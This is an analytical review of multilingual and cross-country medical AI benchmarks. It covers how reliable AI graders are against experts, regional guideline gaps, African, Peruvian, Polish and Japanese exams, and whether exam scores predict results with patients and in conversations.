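GPT-3.5 graded its own answers and marked contradictions ten times as often in Hindi as in English. A gap in that direction is plausible, but GPT-3.5 also rated nine in ten of its English answers better than the expert's, and the human check on its grades was weak. The check covered 103 answers per language, and the annotators saw GPT-3.5's label and reasoning before saying whether they agreed. The researchers wanted three annotators for each answer but found only two for Chinese and one for Hindi.

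The study also tested whether GPT-3.5 could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Its F1 score was up to 14.6% lower in Chinese than in English, and up to 23.4% lower in Hindi. A grader needs this skill, so GPT-3.5 was probably least reliable as a grader in the languages where its answers were worst.

### Ten models write their own answers

*HealMed* has a free-text part with a separate grader and much newer models. Ten models answered 400 questions in each of nine languages. Half the questions came from ExpertQA, a collection of questions by specialists (split into biology and medicine), and half from LiveQA, a collection of questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

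OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded every answer against a reference answer that medical experts had checked. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference, agreement with clinical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. The overall score is the mean of these five scores.

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the three lower-resource ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups. All eight open-weight models averaged 0.42 to 1.38 points lower in the lower-resource languages. The table gives each model's mean over the three datasets.

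| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.31 | 3.52 | 3.33 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.90 | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.90 | 3.47 | 2.95 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 4.06 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.04 | 3.19 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4.15 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
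| MediPhi | 3.86 | 1.89 | 1.78 |

Across all ten models, the share of answers with an overall score below 3 rose from 10.3% in English to 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The grader also flagged language problems:

| Share of answers with the problem | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsuitable medical terms | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Major fluency problems | 39.6% | 52.7% |
| Wrong language, or a confusing mixture | 17.0% | 30.9% |
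| Safety score of 2 or lower | 16.6% | 22.5% |

The first three rows don't count towards the overall score. A correct English answer to a Zulu question could in principle get 5 out of 5, even if the patient couldn't read it. For some models, the overall scores may therefore make the Zulu answers look more useful than they are.

MedGemma-27B scored 9 points below Gemma-3-27B on the Zulu exam and inference questions, mostly because of one implausibly low score. In free-text answers, the two models were only 0.11 apart on the five-point scale, so the 9-point gap probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than harm from medical training.

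### The lowest scores are in English

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored lower in English than in any of the other eight languages. Gemini ranked last of the ten models in English, below MediPhi. MediPhi is unlikely to give better medical answers than Gemini, since it is a small model that answered 59% of HealMed's English MedQA questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 95%.

This result may be because the models were instructed to output only the answer, with no explanations. A model that followed this strictly would write very little and lose marks for completeness. If Gemini followed it most strictly in English, its English score would be low for reasons unrelated to medicine, and its steady scores across languages could hide a real decline in Zulu.

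GPT-5.4's results have a further weakness because the grader, GPT-5.5, comes from the same company. GPT-5.5 may favour GPT-5.4's answers, or it may accept a wrong Zulu term because both models make the same mistake. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both did well on the Zulu exam questions, which is good evidence that they understand medical Zulu, but the only evidence that they write it well is the grader's scores.

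### Checking the grader against experts

The HealMed team compared GPT-5.5's grades with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. The answers came from three models responding to the same 15 questions.

| Language | Experts' mean | Grader's mean | Within one point of each other | Concordance coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 43 of 45 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 40 of 45 | 0.56 |
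| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 29 of 45 | 0.11 |

A concordance coefficient measures how close two sets of scores are to being identical. It is 1 if the grader and the experts give every answer the same score, and about 0 if the grader's scores say nothing about the experts'. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when the grader puts the answers in the right order but is always too harsh. The usual formula is

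concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance of experts' scores + variance of grader's scores + (difference between the means)²]

Suppose both sets of Japanese scores, whose means were 0.76 apart, had a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficient could not exceed 0.46 even if the grader ranked the answers perfectly, and a value of 0.11 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.24. Harshness would then explain much of the poor agreement in Japanese, but the grader and the experts would also disagree about which answers were better.

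One Japanese example shows why GPT-5.5 graded more harshly than the expert. The question asked for the advantages and disadvantages of different DNA and RNA sequencing technologies, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a short general list. The expert took off two points for completeness and gave full marks on the other four criteria, for a mean of 4.6. GPT-5.5 took points off four of the five criteria because the answer didn't compare specific technologies, for a mean of 3.8.

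The average Japanese score is about 0.27 points below the English one, but the grader scored Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than experts did. If the grader is accurate in English, the models' Japanese answers could be better than their English ones. Nobody compared the grader with experts in English, however, so we can conclude very little from the small gaps between higher-resource languages.

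No one checked the grader in Swahili or Zulu either, where the gaps are largest. There is still good reason to think the open-weight models' decline is real. Seven of the eight lost more than 0.9 points in Zulu, and five of those lost about 2, far more than the grader's average error in any language that experts checked. The same grader gave GPT-5.4 a score of 4.23 in Zulu, so it doesn't mark down everything in that language.

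Translation quality had a much smaller effect. The HealMed team tested five open-weight models on the machine-translated questions and the corrected versions. Scores were lower on the corrected versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, but the average change was only 0.06 to 0.12 points. The team suggests that the grader may work better with the literal wording of machine translation.

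### Yes-or-no criteria

AI grading in Japanese can work much better than HealMed's 0.11 suggests. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. The grader only has to decide whether the reply meets each of HealthBench's criteria.

Nine AI graders made 997 of these decisions, and the researchers compared them with physicians' final verdicts. The best, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70, while two physicians grading separately had a kappa of 0.51 with each other. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

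kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of their decisions, which is roughly halfway between the agreement expected by chance (about 50%) and perfect agreement.

All nine AI graders agreed with the final verdicts more than the physicians agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean the graders are better judges than physicians. A group that included physicians had settled the disagreements before the verdicts became final, so the verdicts are a more reliable standard than one physician's opinion.

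Kappa and the concordance coefficient aren't directly comparable, but Japanese clearly doesn't prevent an AI grader from working. The form of the question probably matters more. Checking whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance leaves less room for harsh grading than choosing between a 3 and a 4 for completeness.

Hisada and colleagues also measured how stable the verdicts were. When the main grader marked the same replies again with the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Changing only the translation of the criteria raised this to 10.7%, so the wording had a small effect.

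Evidence of this kind is scarce for lower-resource languages. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 English-language papers on AI graders in healthcare. In studies that compared the graders with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers language-technology research more widely. Of 650 papers that mention AI graders, it found only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or lower-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on a single grader, and the review warns that graders often overestimate performance in lower-resource languages. If they do so in Zulu, the true gap is larger than the one in HealMed's scores.

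### GlobMed's thirty questions

Human graders avoid the problem of an AI that can't read the language, but they don't automatically make scores comparable across languages. Yang and colleagues took 30 HealthBench samples, prepared them in six languages and collected 360 replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.5 graded the English replies. In each of the other languages, two medical experts graded every reply without knowing which model wrote it, and the researchers averaged their scores.

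| Language | Grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 51.1% |
| French | Two experts | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Japanese | Two experts | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| Korean | Two experts | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| Swahili | Two experts | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| Yoruba | Two experts | 54.0% | 60.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that differences between languages persist in open-ended conversations. The scores differ, but English is lowest for both models, the reverse of the pattern in their exam results. English is also the only language graded by an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the language from that of the grader. If GPT-5.5 grades more harshly than the experts, as it did in Japanese and Chinese in HealMed, that alone could explain why English scored lowest.

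Comparisons among the other five languages have a similar problem, because a different pair of experts graded each one. Gemini scored 16 points higher in Swahili than in French, but lenient Swahili graders or strict French ones are a more likely reason than Gemini giving better answers in Swahili. The sample is also small. If scores on individual replies have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 30 replies has a margin of error of about 9 points.

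The two models are easier to compare within a language, since the same people graded both. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead in every language except Swahili, where it trailed by 2 points. To compare English with the rest, the researchers could have asked GPT-5.5 to grade the other 300 replies too. Comparing its scores with the experts' would have shown how harsh or lenient it was in each language.

### Larger tests, and speech

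*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) describes a much larger test, which used all 5,000 HealthBench conversations in Japanese. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, as it had in the original English benchmark. But it was also one of the two models that wrote the replies, and it judged Japanese text against English criteria.

Many patients would rather speak than type, and speech gives a system another way to fail. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) introduces 6,000 health conversations in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish, with 163 hours of recorded speech. Native speakers followed an outline but chose their own words, which avoids the stiff phrasing of translated questions. The recordings cover a range of dialects, and the dataset gives each speaker's age, gender and region.

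The researchers tested speech recognition, speech production and the search for relevant World Health Organization passages. Performance differed between the four languages, although all have plenty of digital text. A system that gets a drug's name wrong in speech recognition will search for the wrong passage, however good its medical knowledge is. Health professionals have not validated the conversations, so the dataset can reveal errors in speech recognition and search but not whether the advice is clinically sound.

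## Does an exam from one country test medicine as practised in another?

A patient with a blood pressure of 134/84 has hypertension in the United States, where the threshold is 130/80, but not in Britain, where doctors diagnose it from 140/90 in the clinic. American guidance recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while England's screening programme starts inviting women at 50. A model can read English well and still apply American guidance to a British patient. The usual MedQA score can't detect this error because the questions are modelled on the American exam.

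Other differences are subtler. According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), US osteoporosis guidelines combine bone density with FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator that uses about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Both approaches aim to find patients at high risk of fracture, but a patient near the threshold could qualify for treatment under only one.

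### The same topics under two sets of guidelines

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether location matters. The researchers used 82 topics on which the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, differ. A Gemini model looked for differences between the editions, such as in diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs and dose limits. It turned each difference into a patient case with US and International versions, which gave 731 pairs.

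Seven Gemini models were then given each patient's region and wrote a plan for each case. The table shows the average share of plans that followed the guidance for that region. The first two rows are calculated from the reported changes.

| What the models had | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case and the region | 69% | 58% | 11.1 points |
| The same, plus web search | 69% | 62% | 6.5 |
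| The same, plus the right region's guideline | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

The models sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, while applying criteria more typical of the United States. A British patient would find such a mistake hard to spot. The models also scored lower with the wrong region's guideline than with no guideline. A hospital outside the United States that connects its model to an American reference work could therefore make the answers worse.

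The 11-point gap applies only to cases chosen because the guidance differs, so the gap across all patients must be much smaller. The researchers tested only Gemini models and also used a Gemini model as the grader. Physicians checked the grader on US cases, where its ratings matched theirs 89% of the time, but they did not check it on the International cases. The International edition combines American, British, European and other guidelines rather than following those of one country, so a model could follow it and still be wrong in Kenya.

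### An African exam in English

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions in English, covering 32 specialties. The researchers told contributing clinicians to use only African sources and no preparation questions for the American exam. Of the 16 countries they count, 13 are in Africa, and the others are the Philippines, the United States and Australia. About two-thirds of the questions are ones a patient might ask. The part most like MedQA is a set of 3,910 multiple-choice questions from experts in five countries.

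In the 2024 results, GPT-4o scored 88.14% on MedQA and 79.28% on these African expert questions, a drop of 8.86 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 5.57 points, from 83.27% to 77.70%. With this many questions, the margin of error on GPT-4o's drop is about two points. But the average drop across all 29 models with both scores was only about two points, and eight models did better on the African questions.

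Olatunji and colleagues give several reasons why African questions might be harder for models trained mainly on Western medical text. Rashes look different on dark skin, cancer patients often see a doctor later, and the right treatment depends on which drugs and equipment are available. These are real differences in medicine, but it is less clear how much of the drop they explain.

### Unfamiliar medicine, harder questions or wrong answers?

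The drop varies greatly by country.

| Source of the questions | Number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 562 | 87% | 84% |
| Malawi | 347 | 85% | 86% |
| Ghana | 1,495 | 82% | 81% |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | 73% | 71% |
| South Africa | 54 | 70% | 72% |

Claude did slightly better on the Kenyan and Malawian questions than on MedQA, and GPT-4o was within about three points of its MedQA score. Most of the overall drop comes from Nigeria. Nigerian medicine is unlikely to be so much further from American medicine than Kenyan medicine is, so the Nigerian questions are probably harder or have more errors in their official answers. The South African figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. (The paper also gives Llama 3 405B just 26% on the Nigerian questions. That must be a mistake, because the model could not have reached its overall 76.3% without getting about 70% of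 them right.)

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the mix of specialties may explain the differences between countries. They found models did better in fields such as kidney medicine and rheumatology than in surgery, pathology, paediatrics, infectious diseases, and obstetrics and gynaecology. But obstetrics and gynaecology makes up 36% of the Kenyan questions and only 21% of the Nigerian ones, and paediatrics has about the same share in Malawi as in Nigeria. Pathology is more common in the Nigerian set, at 17%, but GPT-4o would have had to get nearly all of those questions wrong for pathology alone to explain the 12-point gap between Malawi and Nigeria.

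Models did better on questions that named an African place than on those that didn't, a result that Olatunji and colleagues call counter-intuitive and say needs further investigation. They note that trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, and trainees may write easier questions than professors. A place name can also be a clue. For example, doctors everywhere learn that recent travel to Uganda in a patient with a fever suggests malaria. Questions about Africa don't always require knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. One sample item asks which disease tsetse flies transmit, and any textbook of tropical medicine has the answer (sleeping sickness).

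Clinicians also rated models' answers to multiple-choice questions from 1 to 5 for correctness, without knowing who or what had written them, and marked whether each question needed local African expertise. GPT-4o averaged 4.72 overall and 4.76 on the one-fifth of its answers to questions that needed local expertise. This is evidence against local medicine causing the drop, but it isn't strong, because the raters were lenient. Llama 3 8B averaged 4.28 even though it got fewer than half of the expert questions right.

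A rough calculation supports this. If a fifth of the exam questions need local expertise, GPT-4o would have to score about 45 points lower on them for its overall score to drop by 8.86 points. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, the gap was only 11 points, even on cases selected for their regional differences.

Wrong official answers could also plausibly explain the drop in scores. They would lower strong models' scores the most, because those models would otherwise get more of the affected questions right, and the strongest models did tend to drop the most. Olatunji and colleagues had clinicians review the contributions but give no error rate for the official answers. In blind ratings, the clinicians scored human answers at 4.63, slightly below GPT-4o's, which would be surprising if the human answers were nearly always right and GPT-4o were wrong about a fifth of the time.

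The pattern would look much the same if strong models had memorised some of MedQA. Answer format also affects scores, because MedQA has four options per question while about nine in ten AfriMed-QA questions have five. The extra option should take about 2.5 points off the score of a model that can answer a third of the questions and guesses the rest, but only about half a point off GPT-4o's. So unfamiliar medicine may explain some of GPT-4o's drop, but probably not most of it.

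### Newer models on three countries' questions

*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several models from 2024 and 2025 on MedQA, AfriMed-QA's multiple-choice questions and CMExam, a collection of Chinese medical licensing exam questions.

| Model | MedQA (US) | AfriMed-QA | CMExam (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
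| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 90.0% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 76.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.0% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

All five models still score 4 to 12 points lower on AfriMed-QA than on MedQA. Their ranking changes on the Chinese exam, where Qwen moves from last to first and GPT-4o scores ten points lower than on the American questions. Qwen and Kimi come from Chinese companies and have presumably trained on more Chinese medical text. This may have taught them Chinese practice, the Chinese language or the exam questions themselves, but we can't tell which from the scores. AfriMed-QA is more useful for comparing medical practice between countries because it is in English, like the American exam.

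OpenAI's o3-mini is an exception, with 80.6% on AfriMed-QA and only 74.5% on MedQA. But it had the highest MedQA score of the nine models in MedHELM, so something probably went wrong in the run that produced the 74.5%.

Differences in difficulty within one country can produce far larger gaps in scores than any of these. On a private set of Chinese exams for health professionals, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% at the primary level and 33.6% at the most senior level. It scored 87.5% on questions with one right answer and 27.2% on questions with several. Someone comparing results on an American licensing exam and a senior Chinese exam could therefore easily mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference in medical practice.

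One weakness of the models, overconfidence, doesn't seem to depend on where the questions come from. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the right option from half of a set of 500 MedQA questions and half of a set of 490 AfriMed-QA questions, and told the models they could decline to answer. GPT-5.4 still picked a wrong option on 64% of the altered MedQA questions and 68% of the altered AfriMed-QA ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 81% and 82%. The average across five models was about 70% on both sets.

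Asiedu (2025) says in *AfriMed-QA*, a Google Research post, that the AfriMed-QA questions helped to train MedGemma. A high MedGemma score on them may therefore reflect training on the same or similar questions, so future AfriMed-QA scores will need more careful interpretation.

### Exams from Peru and Poland

*PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,380 questions in Spanish from the exams that Peruvian doctors take to enter specialist training, covering 12 specialties and the years 2018 to 2025, except 2021. The researchers tested ten open medical models. MedGemma-27B did best in nearly every specialty, scoring 89.29% in psychiatry, 77.25% in neurosurgery and 76.13% in radiology. Each percentage comes from several hundred questions, so noise can't explain the 12-point gap between psychiatry and neurosurgery. Most models with fewer than ten billion parameters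 got under half the questions right.

The researchers checked that their software had copied the official answers correctly, but not whether those answers were medically right. All ten models missed 190 questions, or 2.3%, which may be hard, be specific to Peru or have wrong official answers. Almost certainly, 40 of the 190 (21.05%) were from 2025. The paper instead says that no model could answer 21.05% of the 2025 questions, but that would be about 295 questions, more than the 190 missed in all years.

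Carrillo-Larco and colleagues also trained the small MedGemma-4B on Peruvian questions, keeping the 2025 exams for testing. They report that in most exams it beat every other model with fewer than ten billion parameters except OctoMed-7B, and that it outscored MedGemma-27B on three exams. But those three exams are from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the training questions came from those years, so only the 2025 scores can show whether training on local exams teaches a model local medicine.

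*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 38,000 questions for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. The best, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 75.1%. MedGemma-27B averaged 60.0%, well below its Peruvian scores and the 85% it got on HealMed's 75 English MedQA questions. Poland's language and medical practice may both contribute to the gap, but the Polish collection also includes thousands of specialist questions from outside ordinary medicine. The study left out leading commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5, so 75.1% isn't the best AI can do on these exams.

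The Polish study also shows that official answers can become outdated. Six medical experts judged models' free-text answers to questions from exams going back to 2008, and they could reject a question as unclear or invalid. They did so in 167 of 1,200 judgements (14%) because the questions were poor or outdated. Some of these questions may have become unclear only when the researchers removed the answer options. Others were presumably right when examiners wrote them, but the guidelines have since changed. A model that follows current guidelines would lose marks on those questions.

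### Where current models do as well as on MedQA

Japan provides the best evidence that strong models can handle another country's exam in its own language. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models on Japan's national medical licensing exam, which has 400 questions worth 500 points.

| Model | 2025 exam, points | 2026 exam, points | 2026 exam, correct answers |
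|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 478 | 481 | 383 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 474 | 480 | 384 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 478 | 475 | 383 |

About 96% of the answers to the 2026 exam were correct, close to the 96.86% that Freyer and colleagues report for the best model on MedQA. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, two months before the exam, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. Its score was almost the same as on the previous year's exam. These models can correctly answer most of whatever the exam asks that is specific to Japanese medicine.

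Official pass marks are a better guide than raw percentages when comparing exams. *JMed48k* (2026) compares models' scores with the pass marks for 11 Japanese health professions, including nurses and midwives. The pass mark for physicians rose by seven percentage points between 2021 and 2024, while the one for laboratory technologists stayed at 60%. A score of 70% can therefore mean different things in different years, even within one profession and country.

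Traditional medicine is a clearer case of knowledge that an American exam leaves out. *TCMQA* (2026) contains about 38,000 questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own system of diagnosis and treatment. Models scored between 18.95% and 77.98%, so the benchmark is far from saturated. Larger models did better than smaller ones within a family, but size predicted little across families. The researchers conclude that training data matters more than model size. A clinic that practises traditional Chinese medicine would learn very little from a model's MedQA score.

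Even a local exam can miss local conditions if, for example, examiners expect a candidate to order a scan that the nearest clinic can't provide. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues argue in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* that existing benchmarks often fail to reflect the complexity of health systems in those settings. They put together 5,609 clinical questions for frontline care instead of relying on exams.

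## Do exam scores predict results with patients and clinicians?

Exam scores predict clinical performance to some extent. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the clinical results, well below their average correlation of 0.81 with other medical benchmarks.

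Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, which is easier to interpret. If we ignore ties,

chance that the model with the higher MedQA score does better clinically = (1 + tau) / 2

Tau was 0.52, so of two models, the one with the higher MedQA score would do better on a clinical task about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the same calculation for each kind of task.

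| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Higher MedQA score picks the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

MedQA scores are therefore a fair guide to which model knows more medicine, but they poorly predict which one will find the right facts in a patient's notes.

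The figure of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts work with real patients, because many of the "clinical" tasks were exams. Two-thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores correlated at 0.76 with results on specialist board exams, but only at 0.54 with those on written patient cases.

The 0.59 correlation could also be too low, because the average task compared only 3.6 models and random error in such small comparisons tends to weaken the average correlation. With three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties. Random error also makes the breakdown by specialty hard to trust, with correlations from 0.38 in general internal medicine to 0.87 in orthopaedics and other procedural fields.

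Kim and Yoon compared 15 benchmarks, and MedQA predicted clinical results best, but not by much. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, correlated with clinical results at 0.54, the same as MedMCQA. HumanEval, a programming test, reached 0.52. Much of MedQA's predictive power therefore probably comes from measuring general ability, as any hard test would, and not from its medical content.

### Among models with similar scores

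Kim and Yoon's models ranged from small, weak ones to GPT-4o. A hospital usually chooses among a few strong models, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrower. The standard formula is

r in the narrow group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the standard deviation of MedQA scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation across all models. If the strong models' scores are a quarter as spread out, 0.59 falls to about 0.18. The higher MedQA score would then pick the better model less than 60% of the time. Near the maximum it would do even worse, because gaps of two or three questions are mostly chance.

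*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the *Nature Medicine* study on OpenEvidence. It reports no clear difference between GPT-5 (96.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (94.6%) on 500 MedQA questions, but GPT-5 was clearly ahead on 500 HealthBench conversations (97.0% to 90.5%).

Kim and Yoon's studies predate the spread of reasoning models, so their data can't show whether the correlation is still 0.59.

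### When members of the public use a chatbot

A model that knows the answer can help a patient only if the patient describes the right symptoms and understands the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

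The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, and randomly assigned each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no set chatbot. People in the last group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
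|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded.

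The first three rows show that information was lost both on its way to the model and on its way back to the user. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, which favors longer lists, and users listed only 1.3 conditions on average.

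The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether MedQA could have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' success, scenario by scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The lack of correlation is weak evidence because each of the ten scenarios had only about 24 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points at 80% accuracy. The size of the drop from model accuracy to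 user success is much stronger evidence.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or less carefully out of fear. The models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would benefit.

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard that is to settle without real users. As Kucharski recounts, a paper in *Nature Health* found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the researchers had made the model choose an answer after one message, and that about 85% of the failures came from a single scenario. When OpenAI allowed normal replies, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Researchers at Macquarie University also concluded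 that the 52% depended heavily on the test format. A good triage nurse would also ask for more information, but the Oxford study gives reason to doubt that users will always supply it or act on the resulting advice.

### From a written case to a conversation

MedQA gives the model all the relevant facts at once, while a doctor has to ask for them. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference with a test called CRAFT-MD. One AI plays the patient, and the model being tested asks questions until it is ready to give a diagnosis. Of the 2,000 cases, 1,800 came from MedQA, so the medical content was the same and only the format changed. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

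| What GPT-4 received | Four answer options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's first description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 19 points when it had to interview the patient but kept the answer options, and by 33 points when it read the written case without the options. With both changes, it fell by 56 points. Three weaker models also did worse in conversation, and the pattern was similar in all 12 specialties.

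Some of the drop comes from missing information. A written case usually includes examination findings and test results, which a patient describing symptoms in everyday words may leave out. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* adapts CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions and lets the model obtain this information separately. Accuracy again fell from written cases to conversations, but structured access to the data helped.

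GPT-4's figures are out of date, at least for questions without answer options. Cocchieri and colleagues' results imply that GPT-5-mini answered at least 81.9% of MedQA questions correctly in that format. The questions and grading differed from Johri and colleagues', but the gap from GPT-4's 48.6% is too large for these differences to explain fully. These results don't show whether newer models interview patients equally well.

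AI patients aren't a safe substitute for real ones when testing whether exam scores predict results with patients. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the users. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human users, and their success on a given scenario did not predict the humans' success.

### Text from hospital records

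MedQA scores were worst at predicting how well models extract information, which is a large part of what hospitals might use AI for. According to Stanford HAI, a review in *JAMA* found that only 5% of evaluations of medical language models used real patient data. BRIDGE, a benchmark by Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026), has 87 tasks in nine languages, all based on text from real care. Patient records or case reports are used in 68 tasks, and online consultations between patients and doctors in the other 19.

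Wu and colleagues tested 95 models on BRIDGE. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.2 out of 100, whereas it had scored 92 on American exam questions in another study. Wu and colleagues call the gap "sobering", but the two numbers are on different scales because the BRIDGE average combines several kinds of score. The best results also vary widely by task.

| Task | Best score without examples | Best model |
|---|---|---|
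| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sorting text into categories | 70.9 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Finding medical terms | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Summarising records | 34.7 | Gemma-2-27B |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

Some of the low scores reflect unclear instructions more than poor medical ability. With five worked examples in each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the best average rose from 44.8 to 55.5. General medical knowledge isn't enough to predict which phrases a particular team of annotators decided to mark. Coding scores stayed at around 15 even with examples, so coding looks like a real weakness, though a hospital would probably let its model look up codes.

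BRIDGE also shows that tests on clinical text leave out many of the world's patients. It has 35 tasks in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish, but only three to five each in Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian and Portuguese, and none in an African language. Different models led in different languages, with GPT-4o first in Japanese and Qwen2.5-72B first in French. These two rankings are weak evidence for choosing a model because they are based on few tasks, and the tasks differ between languages.

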